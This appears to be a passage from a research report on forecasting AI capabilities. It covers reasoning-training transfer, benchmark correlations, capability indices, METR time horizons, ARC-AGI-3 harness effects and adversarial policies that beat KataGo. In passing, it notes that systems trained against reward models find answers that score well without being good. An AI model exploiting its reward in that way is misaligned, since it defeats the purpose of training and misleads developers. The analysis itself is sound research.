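Fast progress in mathematics is also consistent with strong transfer, so evidence from fields where answers are hard to check is more informative. Writing and general helpfulness are two such fields, and DeepSeek published scores from successive stages of training R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. The first reinforcement learning stage concentrated on reasoning, and the second added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The scores include two preference tests, in which a language model judges which of two replies to an open-ended request is better.

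| Test | First stage, before and after | Second stage, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| Preference (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| Preference (ArenaHard) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Training on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points but left the preference scores roughly unchanged. The preference scores rose sharply only in the second stage, when DeepSeek rewarded preference directly. This agrees with *Where and What to Reward?* and suggests that models improve mostly at what they are rewarded for. However, the second-stage gains may be inflated because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on judgments made with ArenaHard's prompt format.

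A reward model is also a less reliable guide than an answer key. The longer a system trains against a reward model, the more likely it is to find answers that score well without being good. To limit this, DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. It called large-scale reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks that lack a reliable reward, such as writing. A forecaster should therefore ask how well each field's work can be judged automatically. Much professional work is harder to judge this way than a mathematical answer but easier than a business strategy.

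Weak transfer also makes forecasts from compute less reliable. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of two training runs and used them to predict the results of nearly twice as much compute. One of the curves was

$$R(C) = R_0 + B \log(C / C_{\text{ref}})$$

where *R* is the score, *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other symbols are constants. The other curve eventually levels off. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly. Their predictions held up well for mathematics, which the models practised, but were much less dependable for programming and planning. The curves also diverged as compute grew, and which one did better depended on the mixture of training problems.

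### The forecasters' record

Experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a test of reading long passages, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The Institute's current panel disagrees widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60 per cent of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, which is far above the median forecast.

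Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security, partly because some forecasters reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* assesses the benchmark forecasts similarly but notes that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth.

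Forecasters may have improved, or 2025 may have been an easier year to predict. Either way, these tests all have answer keys or automatic scoring, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks like that. This record is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress in mathematics and code. For work that nobody can score automatically, reliable judgments are scarce, which makes it hard both to train models and to tell afterwards whether a forecast was right.

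## Whether progress in different fields moves together

A language model uses one set of weights for many skills, so training a larger one on more text can improve them all at once. This is the main reason to expect a general method to produce progress in many fields together. Yudkowsky argued that this would happen, and Hanson doubted it. But training on reasoning problems has helped some skills much more than others, so we have to measure how closely progress in different fields moves together.

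If AI scores in different fields rise together, forecasters can use one trend line instead of dozens. Otherwise, someone who wants to know when AI will be good at legal work has to study legal work itself.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though the notes on method give these two figures the other way round. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Some pairs have only five models in common, so individual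 correlations are uncertain.

### One scale for many tests

Two models have often taken no test in common, partly because people stop using a test once models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined old tests to new ones by giving every model an ability and every test a difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI uses their method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in. The formula is

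$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- *C<sub>m</sub>* is the ability of model *m*.
- *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.
- α<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's slope. With a steep slope, scores go from low to high over a narrow range of ability.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100 per cent.

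Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. A program adjusted the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Because only differences between ability and difficulty matter, the researchers had to fix the scale, which they did by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. OpenAI's o3 has an ability of 2.51, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is σ(2.51), or about 92 per cent.

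The method can also predict scores on a new test once a few models have taken it. Suppose GPT-4o, with an ability of 1.77, scores 10 per cent, and o1, with an ability of 2.28, scores 40 per cent. Both results fit a test with a difficulty of about 2.4 and a slope of about 3.5. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, so its predicted score is σ(3.5 × 0.25), or about 71 per cent, although it has never taken the test. (The abilities are the published ones, but the test is invented.)

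The formula accounts for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. These scores were among the data used to fit the formula, so it would probably predict new results somewhat less accurately.

The errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a visual test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this specialisation with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

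The largest component gives positive and fairly similar weights to its main benchmarks and accounts for about half of the variation. Only one other component can be distinguished from what random data would produce, and only barely. It gives positive weight to agentic tests, in which a model carries out a multi-step job, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Claude models score highest on this component, and GPT-5 and versions of GPT-4o score lowest.

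Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on many tasks, so anything that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but forecasts would differ. In a contingent world, scores would keep rising together only as long as developers could afford training data and practice tasks for every field, and scores would lag in any field that nobody pays for.

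Epoch AI regards Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make Claude exceptional at mathematics. The mixed results on transfer from reasoning training are slightly stronger evidence, because those experiments changed one kind of training and measured its effect on other skills.

### Skills that improve with time

Two unrelated skills will appear to be correlated if both simply get better every year. Suppose developers release four models a year for three years, and each model takes a translation test and a chess test:

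| Released | Scores of the four models (translation, chess) |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20), (30, 30) |
| Year 2 | (30, 30), (30, 40), (40, 30), (40, 40) |
| Year 3 | (40, 40), (40, 50), (50, 40), (50, 50) |

Within any one year, skill at translation is unrelated to skill at chess. Half of the models that translate well are good at chess, and so are half of those that translate badly. But across all twelve models the rank correlation is 0.74, almost the same as Epoch AI's median, because the later models are better at both. If we subtract each year's average from the scores, the correlation falls to zero.

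Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on the range of the models' release dates. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the 2025 model will score higher on almost any test, which raises the correlation between tests.

In *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), Zhu estimated how much of the agreement between tests comes from release dates. He used scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July, all measured with one harness. Ninety-six model versions had scores on all twelve tests. Zhu applied factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variation that tests share (the common variance). The largest of the three factors he extracted accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance, but release date alone accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor.

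Zhu then subtracted from each score the part that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The largest factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent. The size of the fall is very uncertain because there are so few models, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. A common factor that accounts for well over half of the shared variance among models of similar age would still be strong, so release date probably explains only part of the agreement between tests.

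Subtracting the effect of release date also removes real progress, since later models have better data, methods and training. The adjusted figure is more useful for a buyer choosing between models released in the same month. A forecaster predicting how good models will be in two years needs the shared trend, but that trend may have many separate causes, some of which could stop while others continue.

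Zhu also hid each test in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four tests that imitate paid work, such as professional tasks and customer service, the plain average of a model's other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. Using several factors beat the average only with linear methods, which fitted best. With methods that use decision trees, the average did better. So different kinds of skill seem to vary separately, but a forecaster who ignores this loses little accuracy on tests like these.

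Model size, like release date, can make abilities seem more closely related than they are. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed models with published sizes and found that the main factor in their scores largely reflected size. When he separated the effect of size from the models' abilities, his estimates predicted scores on new tests more accurately than earlier scaling-law methods. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between the tests in that work from 0.64 to 0.48.

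The strength of the common factor may also change over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared models' scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming across successive periods. The largest component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers were mainly building larger models. It accounted for 64 per cent among models from late 2024 and 2025, after reasoning models had arrived. One would expect such a drop if reasoning training helps some skills more than others, but the later figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer calls the result provisional.

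### Task lengths in different fields

An index value has no natural meaning, so even a correct forecast of it may be hard to use. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems can carry out tasks on their own, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

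$$p = \sigma\big(\beta \log_2(h/t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β is a slope, typically about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon has a chance of σ(0.6 × −2), or about 23 per cent, of completing an eight-hour task, and about 77 per cent of completing a half-hour task. This is Epoch AI's formula with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty.

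A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gave GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

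The time horizon is a fairly independent test of the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between index ability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60 per cent of the models METR had measured, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The line accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent, so an average of many tests usually predicted the horizon better than a single test did.

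METR's original tasks were nearly all in software and research. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons in other fields from existing benchmark results:

| Field | Horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
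| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently, by time between failures | Doubles about every 20 months |

Progress was exponential or faster in every field METR examined, which is good evidence that its software results weren't peculiar to its own tasks. But the fields remained at different levels despite similar growth rates. If time horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than those of the leading fields needs about two years to reach their present level, and the leading fields will have advanced further by then. METR also put the lag in computer use at about two years.

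Differences in growth rates matter more over longer periods. In five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows more than 30,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. A forecaster who applied the software trend to self-driving would soon be far too optimistic.

One weak skill can also hold back a whole field. In OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of the failures its creators examined. A model might understand a task perfectly and still fail. METR notes, however, that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models can read the page's text instead of looking at a picture of it.

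Some fields don't have a meaningful horizon. In tests where models answer questions about videos, longer videos are hardly more difficult, probably because a question about an hour-long film may take no more steps than one about a short clip. The price of a freelance programming job also did not predict whether o1 could do it.

Most of the nine benchmarks in METR's comparison covered things that AI does relatively well. METR points out that they largely leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. People may also tend to build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. Tasks that are cheap to run and score are convenient both as benchmarks and as exercises for reinforcement learning, so AI has probably improved less at real work in the same fields than the benchmarks suggest.

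### Limits of the longer tasks

METR has since had trouble measuring progress even in software. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that should take a person at least eight hours. Only five of those 31 times came from timing people who completed the task, and METR estimated the other 26.

The choice of tasks also affected the trend. The horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 when measured with the old collection of tasks, and every 131 days with the new one. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The models had not changed, so a forecaster should allow for errors of at least this size when extending the trend.

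In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that succeeds on nearly all the available tasks could have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the curve can't show which.

METR also stresses that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each one comes with complete instructions, and a program can check the result. The task lengths are based on how long skilled people new to the task take, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

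### Judging new models by their solutions

Once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which model is better, but the record of how each model solved the tasks might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests this idea on past releases in science, mathematics, coding and computer security.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each new group, they took the tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and kept only the new models' correct solutions. A language model judge compared these solutions in pairs with those of earlier models of known ability. The researchers used these comparisons to predict each new model's ability on harder tasks that the judge had not seen.

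For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26 on the ability scale, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous group. The improvement was clearest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14. It was not statistically significant in science or mathematics taken separately.

This baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. Extending the existing trend would probably have produced a better forecast, but the study does not compare its judges with such a forecast. The method also needs solutions from the new model, so it can only estimate the abilities of models that already exist.

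The judges' predictions failed badly in mathematics for early 2025, when the new group included the study's first reasoning models. The average squared error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which the judges underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The researchers suspected that the long written reasoning had confused the judges, but when they repeated the test without it, the error fell only to 3.37. With five models, even that drop could be due to chance. The judges had learned how solution quality relates to ability from models of late 2024, and the new training method had changed that relationship.

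### Forecasting with an index

The same change caused a smaller error in the index. Ho and colleagues projected the trend in the best models' abilities forward from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated abilities over the following year. Every model that set a new record after that point was a reasoning model. Over the whole period they studied, the best ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If this rate continues, the best ability will reach about 4.4 in October 2028.

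An index suits this kind of forecast because it is smoother than any single test and can continue after older tests have become too easy. It can also reveal a change of pace, though not reliably. Ho and colleagues found that growth had nearly doubled after about April 2024, but when they tried their method on artificial data with no acceleration, they still found an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases.

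The forecast still covers only the tests in the index. Developers can raise a model's index value by concentrating on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is excellent in its own field. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and computer security. A model might have a value of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, so an accurate forecast of the general index could still be several points out for one field.

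Forecasting performance in a particular job takes more information. In the invented example, we could predict GPT-5's score because two other models had already taken the test, and we could work out its difficulty and slope from their results. The general index doesn't include these two numbers for nursing or for running a company. Someone would first have to build a good test of the work and find models that can do part of it. If every model fails, we learn only that the difficulty is well above their abilities. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. If no test covers a kind of task, we can't predict when models will be able to do it, even with a perfect forecast of the index.

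## How systems fare in games they have never seen

A benchmark index summarises how well models do on existing tests, many of which developers can prepare for. Forecasters may care just as much about how quickly a system learns a task nobody prepared it for. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based a definition of intelligence and a series of tests on this ability. The third test, a set of video games without instructions, appeared in March 2026, and within six months the best score had risen from 0.5 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

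### Chollet's measure

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying practically unlimited training data, neither of which makes the system better at learning anything else. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, and how much built-in knowledge and experience the system used.

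Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful elsewhere. We can't assume this about a machine. Chollet thinks people impressed by a chess program often credit it with the intelligence of the researchers who made it. AlphaZero did teach itself, but it needed a new network and more than 20 million practice matches for each game it learned. On Chollet's view, its mastery is evidence of a great deal of practice, and we can infer little from it about how broadly the system can adapt.

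One reply is that inefficiency may not matter. If a company can afford to train a system to do accounts, the system will affect accountants whether it learned from ten examples or ten billion. A method that keeps acquiring skills this way could eventually do a large share of paid work. Chollet accepts part of this. He considers task performance the right measure when people want a system only to do that task exactly as specified, but not when it must handle situations its makers did not plan for.

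Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs his tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation accepts that reasoning models can automate any field where the underlying language model has enough knowledge and a program can give exact feedback, but adds that collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive. Efficient learning therefore matters most for work that is rare, changes quickly or leaves few records, because developers cannot buy enough practice for their systems.

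### Games without instructions

Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI performance stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles in the same format, followed in March 2025, and its successor a year later.

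ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit an action. It has to work out what each action does, how the objects on the screen behave and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

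The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

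In the game tu93, the player moves through something like a maze, with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model handled it in a special version of the test that let it write and run code:

1. Astra started with movement and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It worked out rules for combat and put them in a second program.
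3. It wrote a third program to model the patrols.
4. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what actually appeared on the screen, which could reveal a mistake in its rules.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out success by luck, the designers aimed for levels that a random player would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries. They made exceptions for first levels, such as that of the game ls20, which a random player wins once in 355 tries. They had learned from a 2025 preview that some games were too easy to beat by random search, according to ARC Prize. The winning entry in that preview, which scored 12.58 per cent, learned which actions would change the screen and explored widely with them.

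### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. As *Schema* (2026) restates the formula, the score for each completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. Thinking between actions doesn't count toward *a*. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

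Suppose a game has five levels, and people need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three. A system takes 10, 40 and 30, then gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30 per cent. Because the ratio of human to system actions is squared, a system that finishes every level in three times the human number of actions scores only 11 per cent.

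The foundation often states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that every game has been solved by someone new to it. It tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two finished. A typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

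There are 25 public games. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 others, which it calls semi-private, and keeps a further 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. These are scores on the semi-private games with the official harness:

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
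| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. If every game had five levels, a model could score about 0.5 per cent by finishing only the first level in four of the 55 games, at human efficiency. The low starting point was partly deliberate, because the foundation designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Forecasters therefore can't treat 0.5 per cent as a neutral measure of how far models were from human ability in March.

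### What the harness adds

ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra on the same games on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, mainly from what it let the model remember.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI had examined the official harness in July and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its earlier moves and notes but not the plan behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary.

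OpenAI tested these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much text. Astra's results on the semi-private games show how much the harness matters at different settings for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
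| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without it Astra put more of its thinking into the notes it could keep. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

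Many reports of Astra's release compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, scores still rose very sharply, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. A forecaster who put 99.9 on the same trend line as 7.8 would mistake a 37-point gain from better memory management for improvement in the model.

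The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapter score is probably a better guide to what people can do with Astra, since OpenAI uses the same two features in its own products. The adapter may supply part of what the test was meant to measure, since *ARC Prize 2025* listed memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require. But it contains no information about the games, so Astra still had to work out the rules. Astra's score with the adapter suggests that some of the earlier low scores were due more to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

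Other harnesses do supply knowledge of the games. Before launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the software company Agno, reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 with notes taken from GPT-5.6. Chollet had in mind this kind of skill, which comes from knowledge supplied to the system.

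Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, and compares this with the model's official score of 30.16 per cent. The foundation doesn't generally release the hidden games, so the higher score presumably comes from the public games, which are easier. A score on the public games means little by itself, because the foundation has published a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

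### Better adaptation or a familiar kind of puzzle

The rise on the Standard harness is still unexplained. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar things, or they may have practiced so much on similar games that ARC-AGI-3 was no longer unfamiliar.

The best evidence for better adaptation is the number of actions a system takes. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. A system that tried actions blindly would need many more. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and now says it was wrong about the leading models. Once a model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

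Astra's notes also look like a record of learning. In one game, they list which cells to click to rotate or lengthen particular parts of a mechanism, followed by a sequence of changes to make. OpenAI quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the model a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments.

The comparison with humans makes Astra look somewhat better than it should. Participants received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves, and they had a soft limit of 20 minutes a game, so they had reason to try things quickly. Astra could think at length before each action. Its best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

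A larger problem is that the score counts only experience gained during the game. Chollet's definition also includes the knowledge and experience a system starts with, and Astra may have started with a great deal of relevant practice. The foundation believes that systems had such practice for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or design. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The tests use these colours for those numbers, but nobody had told the model so, which strongly suggests that its training data included many such puzzles.

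Developers can train a model for a test even when the test puzzles are secret. They can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful solutions and repeat the process millions of times. The hidden puzzles will then resemble ones the model has practised. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone, solved about 76 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It solved about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so its skill carried over poorly even to harder puzzles in the same format.

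Models could practice similarly for ARC-AGI-3, because a program can run the games and detect a win. Its designers made the hidden games different from the public ones to make this harder. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra covers its play but not its training data, so it doesn't rule out extensive practice on similar games. Even with such practice, the result would be meaningful, because Astra still had to discover the rules of games it had not seen. The most plausible reading is that models have become very good at learning games of this kind, but how far that ability extends beyond them is unknown.

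### Evidence that would separate the two

The most direct test would be a controlled experiment in which researchers train one of two copies of a model on thousands of invented ARC-like games, then test both copies on ARC-AGI-3 and on unfamiliar tasks with a different format. If the practice helped only on ARC-AGI-3, it taught the model a kind of puzzle. Gains on the other tasks as well would mean that it improved adaptation more broadly.

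The records of play could also help show whether a model learned a rule or recalled it from training. A model that has to learn a rule should try something, see the result and then state the rule. If it states an unusual rule before seeing any evidence for it, as Gemini did with the colours, it is probably drawing on training. Designers could also make games that look familiar but break the usual conventions, as researchers did when they altered Atari games to test what agents had learned.

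*DiG-bench* (2026) includes five text games that follow the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but replace the grids with short strings of characters, to test how much of the difficulty comes from visual and spatial reasoning. It did not find the efficiency advantage that people had on the original games, which suggests that the grid format may have accounted for some of that advantage. The comparison is imperfect because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and could not be translated exactly. Running Astra and its predecessors on new games in a different format, with the same harness and full memory for all of them, would show more directly how far the improvement extends.

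## Why skill in training does not settle behaviour in new settings

GPT-6 Astra did well in games it had never seen. But a system can also play one game far better than any human and still lose badly in a kind of position that rarely came up in its training. Designers usually can't foresee such a failure, because with a general learning method they specify what earns reward and leave the system to find a way of earning it.

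Nobody can tell from the training code what strategy a system will learn, and in the trained network that strategy is spread over millions of weights. Watching the system during training doesn't identify the strategy either, because different strategies can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose a robot learns to leave buildings, and in every training building the exit is on the left, under a green sign. "Turn left" and "go to the green sign" earn the same reward, so a perfect score can't show which the robot has learned. The two strategies lead to different behaviour only in a building where the exit and its green sign are on the right.

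### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so they chose it as the target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained attacker networks solely to beat KataGo.

An attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's. Because the attacker starts from random weights and would lose every game against the full program, its training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to later versions and deeper search as it started to win.

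The first attacker won through a scoring technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained with, it got no points for a region that contained a few stray enemy stones. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the attacker won on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this attacker.

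Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the repaired program, with about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's search for each move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it runs 4,096 simulations per move. With 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each.

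The second attack exploits a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones. A connected group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, and the opponent captures it by filling the last one. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, the network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning is above 99 per cent. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

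Amateurs beat this attacker easily, so it can't be beating KataGo by playing good Go. A single rating for each player can't represent these results. Winning 97.3 per cent of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would put the attacker far above KataGo. The amateurs who beat the attacker would then rank above both, although KataGo easily beats amateurs in normal play. Such ratings describe results well only if strength carries over from one opponent to the next. Indices that give each AI model one ability value rely on a similar assumption about tests.

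People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several other strong programs. The attacker itself did less well against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

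KataGo's developer has offered two related explanations. One, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, is that the network gets too little practice with rings, which are rare in self-play, and what it learns about fights between ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough to them. The other, in an earlier comment on *Go has been un-solved*, is that the network may judge groups by a simple rule that passes counts of liberties from stone to stone. Such a rule would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to find a better one. On a ring, the counts could travel all the way round, and the network would count too many liberties.

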